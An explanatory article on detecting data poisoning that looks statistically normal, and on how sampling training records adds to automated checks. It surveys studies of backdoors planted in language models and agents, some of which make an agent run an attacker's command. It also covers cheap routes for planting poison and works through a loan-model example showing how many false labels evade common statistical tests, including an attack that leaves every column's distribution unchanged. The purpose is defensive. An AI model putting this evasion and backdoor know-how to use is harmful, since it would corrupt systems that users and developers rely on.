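# Detecting data poisoning that looks statistically normal, and what human sampling of training records adds

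## What data poisoning is and the two ways it stays hidden

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from. The model learns its behaviour from examples, so someone who can alter the examples can alter the behaviour without touching the model or its code. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Spam filters were another early target. Researchers have since poisoned models for malware detection, image recognition and language processing, as well as models that learn from tables of medical or financial data.

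A training record is one item in a training set, such as a document, a labelled image or a row of a table. A poisoned record is one that someone added or altered to change what the model learns. The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned records, and the poison rate, p = k/N, is their share of all N records. An attack can be substantial by count but tiny by rate. For example, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that 250 documents could plant hidden behaviour in a large language model.

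### Labels, content and triggers

Many training records pair content with a label that gives the right answer for it, such as a photograph with the label "house". A label attack produces records whose label doesn't fit the content. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of guidance from a software security non-profit, gives the example of an attacker who breaks into an image database and adds pictures of houses labelled "fighter planes", so that the camera system of an autonomous missile mistakes houses for targets.

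In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes a small change to the picture or file itself, and the label still looks right to a person. NIST regards this as the realistic case when the attacker doesn't control the labelling. For instance, anyone can submit a program file to the platforms that collect malware samples, but antivirus signatures determine its label. Clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned records to work than backdoor attacks that also change labels.

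A backdoor is behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published case, from 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them all as a single class. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Later researchers used sunglasses, earrings and natural-looking reflections as triggers. A backdoor can rely on false labels, as the 2017 one did, or on altered content alone.

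### Why ordinary test scores stay the same

In some attacks, the attacker wants the model to fail for everyone. NIST calls these availability attacks, because a model that makes enough mistakes becomes unusable. Nelson and colleagues attacked an early spam filter by creating spam messages full of words common in legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Such an attack usually shows up as a sharp drop in standard performance measures. It may also require the attacker to alter a large share of the training set, at least if they only change labels.

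Other attackers want to change the model's output only for chosen inputs, such as one person's application or any input with the trigger. Ordinary testing can miss this. Developers measure accuracy as the share of cases the model gets right in a test set, which they keep out of training. If the test set contains none of the chosen inputs, those inputs can't affect the score, and if it contains a few, the effect is negligible. Two wrong answers in a test set of 10,000 lower accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and nobody investigates a change of that size.

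Attackers can also choose inputs that testers are unlikely to have. In a variation on OWASP's missile example, the attacker poisons only pictures of houses with white crosses on the door, which do not normally occur, and later paints the crosses on real doors. A commercial equivalent would be a fraud model that ignores transactions of one particular amount. Testing on additional ordinary cases would not expose either attack.

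Subpopulation poisoning is a middle case in which the attacker targets everyone who shares certain features, such as applicants of one age group in one region. It matters for anyone who works with tables because there is a version for tabular data that uses only false labels. Researchers had tested nearly all the single-target clean-label attacks in NIST's catalogue only on images, and it would be a stretch to assume that those attacks carry over to rows of loan data.

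### How poison gets in

The open web is probably the cheapest place to plant poisoned data. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and the pictures remain on other people's sites. If a site's owner lets its domain expire, whoever buys the domain controls what later users of the list download from it. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, puts the price of enough control for an effective attack at about 1,000 dollars in many instances and as little as 60 dollars in some. Collaborative sites have a related weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a known schedule, so an attacker can make a false edit shortly before a copy is made, leaving other editors little time to correct it. The agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

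Buying data exposes the buyer to the supplier's security problems. Someone can alter the records at the supplier, in transit or in the buyer's storage, and the buyer can prevent only the last of these on its own. Outsourced labelling gives an attacker less access, but a contractor who controls only the labels can still carry out a label attack.

Many systems also learn from their own use. A shop's recommendation model, for example, retrains on customer reviews. OWASP describes attackers using fake accounts to post favourable reviews until the model recommends a product more often, which requires no break-in. Insiders can use several of these routes at once with legitimate credentials, so the NSA and its partners ask organisations to protect data from the moment it arrives, against their own staff as well as outsiders.

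### The checks in use

The simplest defence is a set of format rules: income must be a number, a date must exist, an age must fall within a permitted range. These rules are designed to find mistakes, and they help only against careless attackers. A distributional check compares summary statistics of new data with those of reference data. It often looks at marginal distributions, meaning the spread of values in each feature taken alone. Spain's AI supervisor AESIA (2025), in a non-binding guide to cybersecurity for AI systems, recommends checking relationships between variables as well. Related outlier methods score each record by how far it lies from the rest.

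Other detectors use a trained model. One early method adds a record to the training data and excludes it if the model's accuracy falls. Others look for a group of records whose patterns of activity inside the model differ from the rest. The remaining check is human review, in which a person reads the record and judges whether it is sound.

How much statistical methods can find depends on whether poisoned records are statistically unusual, and the guidance is divided on this. *Subverting AI's Intellect*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that altered records will probably be outliers because attackers change as few records as possible and want each to have the greatest effect. OWASP warns that a skilled attacker can design records that blend into the normal distribution. OWASP's view is more convincing because a record can strongly influence a model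 without containing any unusual value. For example, a false label on an ordinary applicant's record leaves every other field unchanged. NIST's review of the research also supports OWASP's view, reporting that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, and less well against stealthy attacks.

### Rare or unrecognisable

Suppose a lender trains a credit model on 1,000,000 past loan applications. Each record holds the applicant's details and a label showing whether the borrower repaid. The records come from 40 sources, including branches, brokers and a portfolio bought from another bank. One source supplied 20,000 records, and somebody there has altered 500 of them without the lender's knowledge so that the model will favour a certain kind of applicant. The poison count is 500, and the poison rate is 0.05%, or one record in 2,000.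 Within the affected source, the rate is 2.5%, or one in 40.

Poisoned records may escape review because they are rare. A random sample of 200 records from the whole million will contain 0.1 poisoned records on average, and about nine in ten such samples will contain none, however skilled the reviewer is.

A poisoned record can also stay hidden because a reviewer who sees it doesn't recognise it as poisoned. Suppose the reviewer happens to take the 200 records from the affected source, and about five of them are poisoned. If each of the five shows a plausible applicant and a plausible outcome, the reviewer will probably approve them all. The recorded outcomes differ from what actually happened to the loans, but the reviewer can only discover this by checking the payment ledger.

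A short formula keeps the two apart. Let n be the number of records under review and s the reviewer sensitivity, the chance that a reviewer who is shown a poisoned record flags it. For a random sample, the expected number of poisoned records that the reviewer flags is

n × p × s.

When poisoned records are rare, p is low, and the lender can compensate by reading more records or by sampling where p is likely to be higher. When poisoned records are hard to recognise, s is low, and a bigger sample is a poor remedy. If s is zero, a review of all 1,000,000 records finds nothing. The lender then has to raise s by giving reviewers outside evidence, such as the original application file, or use controls that do not depend on how a record looks, such as a reliable history of who changed it.

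How well people spot poisoned records depends heavily on the kind of data. A picture of a house labeled "fighter plane" is obviously wrong to anyone who looks, but hard to find with summary statistics, because the picture itself is ordinary and a few hundred such records would hardly change the label counts in a large collection. If the pixels are faintly altered instead, a detector may do better than a person by picking up a pattern that no eye can see.

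Two loan applicants with identical details can have different outcomes, one repaying and the other defaulting, so a false "repaid" label need not look wrong. An attacker who can change labels in the loan table can therefore create records that look right to a person without using a clean-label attack. This means the greater difficulty of clean-label attacks is little reassurance to the lender.

### The claim to be tested

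*Data Poisoning*, a page of compliance guidance for AI systems, describes four layers of control. Developers log every change to the training data with the name of the person who made it, run statistical checks before training, restrict who may edit the data, and test the model after each round of retraining on sentinel inputs, which are fixed inputs with known correct outputs. According to the page, a sophisticated attack may still pass the statistical checks by changing so few records that the overall distribution stays within normal bounds. It therefore proposes adding "periodic manual review of random training record samples" for high-risk systems, which under the EU AI Act include those used for credit scoring and recruitment and are subject to special duties.

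The first half of this is sound, and NIST and OWASP both support it, but it gives the second half less support than it seems to. A low poison rate hides an attack from both summary statistics and random samples. In the loan example, 500 false labels would change the overall repayment rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, and most samples of 200 records would contain none of them. Random review might still be worth the effort if the sample is large enough and people recognise something in the records that the software does not. Both conditions depend on numbers, but *Data Poisoning* gives no sample size, interval between reviews or estimate of reviewer sensitivity.

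Several official and industry texts are close to this claim but differ from it in important ways. OWASP advises organisations to combine automated methods with human oversight for critical data, but the stated purpose is to identify anomalies accurately and deal with them. If reviewers see only what the software flags, they will never see a poisoned record that looks normal. HITRUST, an organisation that assesses information security, has a certification requirement to check training data for poisoned samples. The requirement gives statistical methods, manual inspection and automated means as examples, so its wording would allow an organisation to rely on statistics alone.

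AESIA's table of controls against poisoning includes three methods for detecting outliers and a periodic check that the distributions remain stable. If a distribution changes significantly, the provider is to investigate what changed in the data. But 500 altered rows in a million may never shift a distribution enough to trigger that investigation, and the table does not include manual review of random records.

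The NSA and its partners also recommend anomaly detection. They consider an abrupt, dramatic change more likely to indicate an attack and a gradual one more likely to indicate ordinary drift. An attack on the scale of the loan example may produce neither. The agencies also warn that even on websites whose editors check changes before publication, subtle edits such as hidden watermarks can "appear valid to human reviewers" and still affect what a model learns.

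## Choosing the smallest attack to plan for

To use the formula n × p × s, the lender has to estimate the poison rate by assuming a number of poisoned records, k. If k is too high, the checks will miss smaller attacks that still work. Setting it too low makes the workload impossible, since the lender would have to read all 1,000,000 records to be certain of seeing a single poisoned one. A sensible k is the smallest number of poisoned records that could cause harm the organisation cares about. The best evidence for that number comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own models with known amounts of data.

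### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of a language model's training text or a fixed number of documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable values) from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest model therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

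Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a fixed trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They compared the perplexity of each model's responses to 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

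The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack kept working even though the poison rate fell by a factor of more than 20. A second experiment had the same result with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned samples, not the rate.

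They found much the same in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of records. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the German backdoor passed 80% success at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The curve that they fitted to these results, in the notation used here, is

success rate = (2/N)^(0.9^k).

On this curve, raising N from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the count needed for any given success rate by only about five records. The researchers warn against extrapolating far from the curve, because other equations could fit the same data. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model, had a much larger effect than N. In sets of 1,000 records, the count needed for 80% success was 20 at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.

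All of these backdoors were simple. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers had more difficulty planting backdoors that insert bad code or bypass safety guardrails. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened it substantially in GPT-3.5-turbo. But those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, so whoever chose them already knew which behaviour to correct. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't count on the same result.

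### Harder behaviour and better-chosen records

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described a more ambitious attack, a backdoor meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's command. The researchers poisoned only the initial training text, which totaled 100 billion tokens, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the most effective version of the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. This figure favors the attacker because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

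The researchers tested lower doses only with a weaker trigger and in single runs. Success fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, a rate of 0.0005%. That is ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish, yet it barely produced this behaviour, so 250 can't be a universal figure. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether count or rate was responsible, because the training text stayed the same size and both fell together.

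*SilentCall* (2026) reports that, in 161 runs testing a hidden behaviour in fine-tuned agents, success depended on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the training data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned records succeeded. That is about ten times the number GPT-3.5-turbo needed for the German backdoor, so k depends on what the attacker wants the model to do as well as on the kind of system.

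The smallest effective attack also depends on which poisoned records the attacker uses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned records fixed, and changed only which poisoned records they used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Experimenters usually pick poisoned records at random from a pool of candidates, so an attacker who can test many selections in advance may need fewer records than a published threshold suggests.

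### When count matters and when rate does

The backdoor results have a plausible explanation. If a trigger never appears in the clean data, no clean record shows the model a different response to it, so adding clean records does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting the poison with clean examples could even strengthen the effect. In its experiments, a model trained only on poisoned examples gave the planted response at most 2% of the time.

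Rate matters when clean records cover the same ground as the poison. The clearest case is an attack on a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

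Δ ≈ C × p^a.

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training length. The researchers prove that a would normally equal 2 if the model responded smoothly to small amounts of poison. Ten times as much clean data would then cut the damage from a fixed number of poisoned records by a factor of about 100. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, but a fixed number of poisoned records does less damage in a larger training set whenever a is positive.

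Opinions seem to behave similarly. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They increased the model from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and the training text in proportion, while keeping the poison's share of the tokens constant. The largest model was trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet the shift in preference stayed roughly the same, as expected if the effect depends on the poison's share. The effect of Phantom Transfer, an attack on fine-tuning data discussed again in a later section, also depends on the poison's share.

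False medical claims have to compete with correct text on the same subject. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding medical misinformation written by an AI system. According to the hospital, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. Its account doesn't give the size of the increase, so it supports planning for small attacks but doesn't show how harm grows with the amount of misinformation. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% would be a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. That could be a large share of the corpus's text on one uncommon operation.

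The standard open benchmarks for medical models did not reveal the poisoned ones. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that models poisoned during fine-tuning also scored about as well as clean ones on general medical tests. In the *Nature Medicine* study, a program that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships worked better, catching 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

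There is less evidence on tabular data. *CatBack* (2025) tests a backdoor on several tabular models, including XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. With 1% of the records poisoned, the attack on XGBoost succeeded 93% to 99% of the time on two of the datasets. But 1% of the lender's data would be 10,000 records, 20 times the number in the loan example, and the attack uses a trigger rather than the false labels used in the loan attack. The result shows that tabular models are vulnerable, but it doesn't suggest a minimum for k.

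### From planted records to training records

An attacker on the open web can't be sure that planted material will reach a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for comments posted on public web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of such pages, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus has to try roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. The poison count k includes only records that reach the training set, so the 190,000 attempts are not a reason for a developer whose filters remove most planted text to plan for a larger k.

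Image collections that consist of web addresses gave attackers a more certain route. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the price of the expired-domain attack described earlier. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought some of the domains and logged more than 800 downloads of datasets that they could have poisoned, but they served no images.

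To test how much poison an attack needs, the researchers then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and left the captions unchanged. The trained model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter block a harmless image, succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could therefore afford far more images than the attack required. However, only images with suitable captions would work, and the researchers budgeted 1,000 dollars for those.

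Six of the ten datasets in the original study have since adopted integrity checks, which let a downloader detect a changed image (covered in a later section). The 60-dollar price no longer applies to anyone who uses those checks. The problem remains, however, because three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version came without them.

### Demonstrations, campaigns and harm

All of these results come from demonstrations in which researchers poisoned their own models or simulated how poison would arrive, and in none of them is there documented harm to users of a deployed system. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. They found one match in one dataset, a domain whose new owner was serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. The search covered only one method of attack, and for LAION-400M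 it ended in August 2022, so it's weak evidence about what attackers do now.

In January 2026, Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a publicly announced campaign to feed AI companies' automated web crawlers data meant to sabotage their models. According to the report, its members work for major US AI companies. The announcement is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish that any model has learned from the material. General damage to a model also depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned, so a campaign to cause it needs a large volume of junk, which is probably easier to filter than a few hundred carefully made documents.

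Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a web page with an invented ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Developers do not retrain large models that quickly, so the chatbots had probably retrieved the page while answering. If so, a review of training records would not have caught the false claim, because it was never in the training set.

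These accounts contain no measured sizes for successful real attacks, so for now a defender has to set k from experiments and the structure of their own data.

### Setting k for a particular system

The defender should first describe the harm concretely, such as "the model approves applicants from this group whom it should decline". If the harm is a general loss of quality, the defender should set a rate of poisoned records instead of a count. Otherwise, the table gives a starting count.

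| System | Starting value for k | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained from scratch on web text | 250 documents | Souly and colleagues: 250 worked and 100 failed, for a simple backdoor |
| Fine-tuned language model | 50 records, or 20 with a high learning rate | Souly and colleagues, again for a simple backdoor |
| Image model trained on captioned web images | 1,000 images | Carlini and colleagues: this count worked, and a smaller one might |
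| Model trained on a table | Calculate it from the smallest group that matters | *CatBack* starts at 1%, too high to serve as a minimum |

A defender who worries only about complex behaviour could justify a higher figure for language models, since Hu and colleagues found little effect from 2,500 poisoned documents. A large training set alone is a poor reason to go higher. Record length matters too, because Anthropic points out that an attacker who is guaranteed one web page in the training set can make that page longer, so one very long record may have the effect of several.

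For a table, the defender can estimate k directly. Suppose the lender is most concerned about self-employed applicants in one region. It has 10,000 past loans to such people, all from the same source, and 12% of them defaulted. The lender declines applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 7%. If the model learns the default rate recorded for the group, an attacker has to bring that rate down from 12% to 7% by changing "defaulted" to "repaid". With m for the number of records in the group, d for the true default rate and t for the lender's threshold,

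k = m × (d − t) = 10,000 × (0.12 − 0.07) = 500.

This is the attack in the running example, which edits 500 of the million records, or 0.05%. Someone who could add loans but not edit existing ones would need about 7,100 invented repaid loans to reach the same 7%, because the 1,200 real defaults would stay in the data. Permission to edit labels therefore makes the attack about 14 times smaller.

The calculation assumes that the model can treat this group separately. A simple model that can't would need more false labels before its decisions changed. A smaller group needs fewer, so with 1,000 loans and the same default rates, k drops to 50. The lender has to make a business judgement about the smallest group whose wrongful approval would cost more than it is willing to lose.

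The lender can then test the figure by changing 500 labels in a separate copy of the data, retraining the model and comparing its decisions. If the group's approvals rise, the lender should repeat the test with 250 labels and keep halving until the effect disappears, then plan for the smallest count that still raised approvals. It should try several selections of records at each count, because the choice of records mattered so much in the experiments of Muhamed and colleagues. Until the lender has run this test, 500 is a reasonable planning figure for this group.

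## Running automated data validation and calculating what it misses

With k set at 500, the lender can work out what its automated checks would report. Suppose each of its 1,000,000 records has 30 columns, including the label, and 10% of all the loans defaulted. The attack still puts false "repaid" labels on 500 of one source's loans to self-employed people. Suppose also that this source made 20,000 loans, all in the affected region. Half went to self-employed people, and 12% of those loans defaulted. The other half went to salaried people, and 8% of those defaulted, so the source's overall default rate is also 10%.

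### Format and range rules

A validation run usually starts with format and range rules, which users can write in tools such as the open-source program Great Expectations. All 500 false labels pass these rules because "repaid" is a permitted value.

Such rules can also allow more bad values than they appear to. In Great Expectations, the "mostly" setting is the share of values that must satisfy a rule. At 0.99, a column of a million values passes with up to 10,000 violations, 20 times the size of the attack. TensorFlow Data Validation, Google's open-source library, can infer rules from a sample of the data for the user to correct. If the sample already contains poison, the inferred list of permitted values may include the attacker's values.

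Rules that compare columns are more useful here. A loan marked "repaid" should have a zero balance and a final payment date. If the table has those fields, one rule catches all 500 false labels, however low the poison rate, unless the attacker edited the other fields too. A lender should write as many of these rules as its data allows. The calculations below assume that the table has no such fields, so detection depends on statistics alone.

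### Tests on each column

Distributional checks come next. For a column of numbers, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of new records with a value of x or less, and G(x) the same share in the reference data. The test takes the largest gap between the two,

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

and raises an alarm at the 5% level when

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)),

where n and m are the numbers of new and reference records. The 5% level means that about one clean column in 20 will raise an alarm by chance.

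If the attacker had altered incomes instead of labels, changing 500 values in a million could move F by at most 0.0005 at any point. With a reference set of the same size, the alarm level is 0.0019, almost four times as large.

For labels and other categories, the usual choice is the chi-squared test. It compares the number of records in each category, O, with the number to expect if both datasets had the same proportions, E:

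χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

With two possible outcomes, the test raises an alarm when χ² exceeds 3.84. The false labels lower the overall default rate from 10% to 9.95%, which by itself produces a χ² of about 1.4. Chance variation will sometimes push the total above 3.84, so the test would raise an alarm about 22% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no poison. But anyone who investigated the alarm would probably dismiss it because the change is so small.

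Credit modellers often use the population stability index. They divide a column into bins, commonly ten, and compare each bin's share of the new data, a, with its share of the reference data, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e).

A population stability index below 0.1 conventionally means that the column is stable. If a bin that held 10% of the records gains all 500 altered ones, the index is about 0.000003.

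Current tools tend to use measures of this last kind on large datasets. Evidently, an open-source monitoring library, uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and chi-squared tests by default for up to 1,000 records. Above that it switches to distance measures with an alarm level of 0.1. For categories it uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would reach 0.1 only if about two thirds of the lender's recorded defaults disappeared. By default, Evidently also reports drift in the dataset as a whole only if at least half the columns have drifted, which an attack on one column can't cause. TensorFlow Data Validation measures the largest change in any category's share between the two datasets. The user chooses the alarm level, but 500 records can't move this measure by more than 0.0005 either.

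These defaults are sensible for monitoring a model. On a million records, a significance test will flag differences far too small to affect the model's overall accuracy, and the monitoring team doesn't want alerts about them. But an attack on one group of borrowers also produces a difference that small.

### The same tests on one source

The results change if the lender compares the affected source's 20,000 records with the same source's previous delivery, also of 20,000. The 500 altered records then make up 2.5% of the data being checked. The table shows the attack's effect on each measure, excluding chance variation.

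| Measure | Whole set | Affected source |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, if the attacker altered incomes | at most 0.0005 (alarm at 0.0019) | at most 0.025 (alarm at 0.014) |
| Chi-squared on the label | 1.4 (alarm at 3.84) | 78 (alarm at 3.84) |
| Stability index on the label | 0.000003 (alarm at 0.1) | 0.008 (alarm at 0.1) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance on the label | 0.0006 (alarm at 0.1) | 0.03 (alarm at 0.1) |

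The chi-squared test now detects the attack easily. At the 5% significance level, it has a 90% chance of raising an alarm if this source contains about 190 false labels, compared with about 1,400 when the test is run on the whole set.

The stability index still raises no alarm. Even among self-employed borrowers alone, where the attacker has achieved the intended drop in the default rate from 12% to 7%, the index is only 0.03. It misses the change because the alarm level is fixed, regardless of the number of records. On clean data, the index tends to be close to a chi-squared value multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of records on each side, so the lender can use that to set a better level. For two outcomes and 20,000 records on each side, this gives 3.84 × (1/20,000 + 1/20,000), or about 0.0004. The source's index of 0.008 is about 20 times that level.

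Testing by source produces more false alarms, though. Thirty columns in 40 sources make 1,200 tests, and at the 5% level about 60 will raise false alarms in every run. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the lender has to raise the chi-squared threshold from 3.84 to about 17 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold from 0.014 to about 0.023. The false labels, with a chi-squared value of 78, would still be caught easily. Altered incomes would barely exceed 0.023, and only if they all moved across the same point in the same direction. If the attacker raised half of them and lowered the other half, the gap could be half as large and the test would probably miss it.

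Real changes in a source's default rate are a harder problem, because more records don't reduce them. A source may lend in a town where a large employer has closed, or it may have tightened its lending rules. If a source's default rate normally moves by two or three percentage points from one delivery to the next, a drop of 2.5 points is poor evidence of an attack. The lender needs several past deliveries from each source to know how much its rate normally moves.

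The previous delivery may also contain poison. An attacker who adds 100 more false labels with each delivery moves the source's default rate by half a percentage point each time, which gives a chi-squared value of only about 3 per step. The lender can counter this by comparing each delivery with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one.

### Why concentration matters more than size

Chance variation in a count grows with the square root of the number of records, so moving from 20,000 records to a million, 50 times as many, raised the number of false labels needed for detection only about sevenfold. Even when every altered value shifts in the same direction, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with an equal-sized reference sample detects the poison only when the number of altered records, k, exceeds about 1.9 × √N, where N is the total number of records. That is about 1,900 records in a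 million, or 270 in 20,000. These tests therefore miss poison that an attacker spreads over ordinary values when k is small compared with √N.

The same number of records can be obvious if they are concentrated in a part of the data that is normally almost empty. Suppose about 100 of the million loans usually have the purpose "boat", give or take ten, and the new data has 600. The increase of 500 is 50 times the normal variation. A chi-squared test, or a simple list of categories with their old and new counts, would show it at once. The stability index would be about 0.0009 and the largest change in any category's share 0.0005, so a lender who relied on either measure with an ordinary alarm threshold would still miss it.

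Numbers can gather in the same way at the extremes of a column. Statisticians study this as a sparse mixture, in which most values follow a known bell curve and a small fraction come from the same curve shifted by μ standard deviations. When k is somewhat smaller than √N, theory puts the limit of detection at roughly

μ = √(2 × ln(√N / k)).

With N at a million and k at 500, μ is about 1.2. If the altered values are shifted further from normal than this, the best possible test can detect that something is wrong, even though the column's average would hardly move. One such test, called higher criticism, compares the number of records beyond each point in the tail with the number expected under the bell curve. Identifying the altered records takes a larger shift, roughly √(2 × ln(N / k)), or 3.9 standard deviations. If the shift is between 1.2 and 3.9 standard deviations, the lender could know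 that a column contains poison but be unable to remove it.

These limits are exact only for infinitely large datasets whose clean distribution is known. No lender has such a dataset, so the limits give a sense of scale but can't be used directly as settings for a tool. They also don't help with the false labels, because a label has only two possible values and neither is extreme.

### Scoring whole records with Isolation Forest

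After testing columns, a validation run often scores each record for how unusual it is. Isolation Forest is a popular method for tables. It takes a small random sample, often of 256 records, picks a column at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value. It then repeats this on each part until nearly every record is alone. Unusual records tend to end up alone after few cuts. The method does this with many samples and gives each record the score

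2^(−h / c),

where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the record and c is the number typical for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 records. A record that is alone after four cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes the typical number scores 0.5. Users either flag everything above 0.5 or choose a share of records to flag.

Suppose the lender flags the highest-scoring 1%, or 10,000 records. This kind of scoring usually excludes the label, which is all the attacker changed, so the 500 poisoned records keep their original scores. Unless these borrowers were already unusual, about five of the 500 will be among the 10,000 flagged. That is one in 2,000, the same rate as in the whole set, so reading flagged records is no more likely to turn up poison than reading the same number at random.

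Including the label would make detection slightly worse. Defaults are rare, so changing "defaulted" to "repaid" gives a record a more common value and tends to lower its score.

Isolation Forest is still worth running because it may catch careless attackers who invent applicants with absurd values. But it ranks records by how unusual they are, so if the user sets it to flag 1%, it will flag 10,000 records whether or not any are poisoned. A long list of flagged records is therefore not evidence of an attack, and the data may still contain poison after someone has reviewed the whole list.

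### Attacks that leave every column unchanged

An attacker who knows that the lender tests each source's default rate can keep that rate constant by also falsely changing 500 salaried borrowers' labels from "repaid" to "defaulted".

| Borrowers at the affected source | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, before | 8,800 | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| Salaried, before | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |
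| Self-employed, after | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |
| Salaried, after | 8,700 | 1,300 | 10,000 |

Before and after the attack, the data contain 18,000 repaid loans, 2,000 defaults and 10,000 borrowers of each kind. Every marginal distribution is unchanged, so every single-column test described so far will return the same result as before. But the default rate among self-employed borrowers has fallen from 12% to 7%.

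Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe the general form of this attack. The four shares in a two-by-two table are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The attacker adds an amount ε to a and d and subtracts it from b and c. This leaves every row and column total unchanged but raises the correlation between the two features by ε divided by the square root of the product of the four totals. In the loan table, ε is 500/20,000, or 0.025, and the correlation between being self-employed and repaying rises by 0.17, from −0.07 to 0.10.

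The same applies to numbers. Swapping the incomes in two records leaves the income column with exactly the same values, so no test on that column alone can detect the change. The swap can still strengthen or weaken the link between income and another column.

Mohus and colleagues sort attacks into levels by the simplest check that would reveal them. A level-0 attack changes the number of records, a level-1 attack changes the distribution of one feature, and a level-2 attack changes only how two features occur together. With N records and M features, the work of checking is proportional to N at level 0, N × M at level 1 and N × M² at level 2. They call this growth exponential and the level-2 check infeasible in practice, but their formula is quadratic in M. The lender's 30 columns make 435 pairs, which an ordinary computer can easily tabulate over a million records.

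For a table, false alarms are a bigger obstacle than computing time. Testing 435 pairs in each of 40 sources makes 17,400 tests, and about 870 would raise false alarms at the 5% level. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% means raising the chi-squared threshold to about 22. The attack in the table still exceeds that, with a value of about 145 for the self-employed default rate. However, an attacker can instead use one of the 4,060 combinations of three columns or the 27,405 combinations of four, and each step requires a higher threshold. Photographs and free text are even harder to check, because they don't come with a list of features to pair up and the attacker can choose any property, including one that nobody has labelled.

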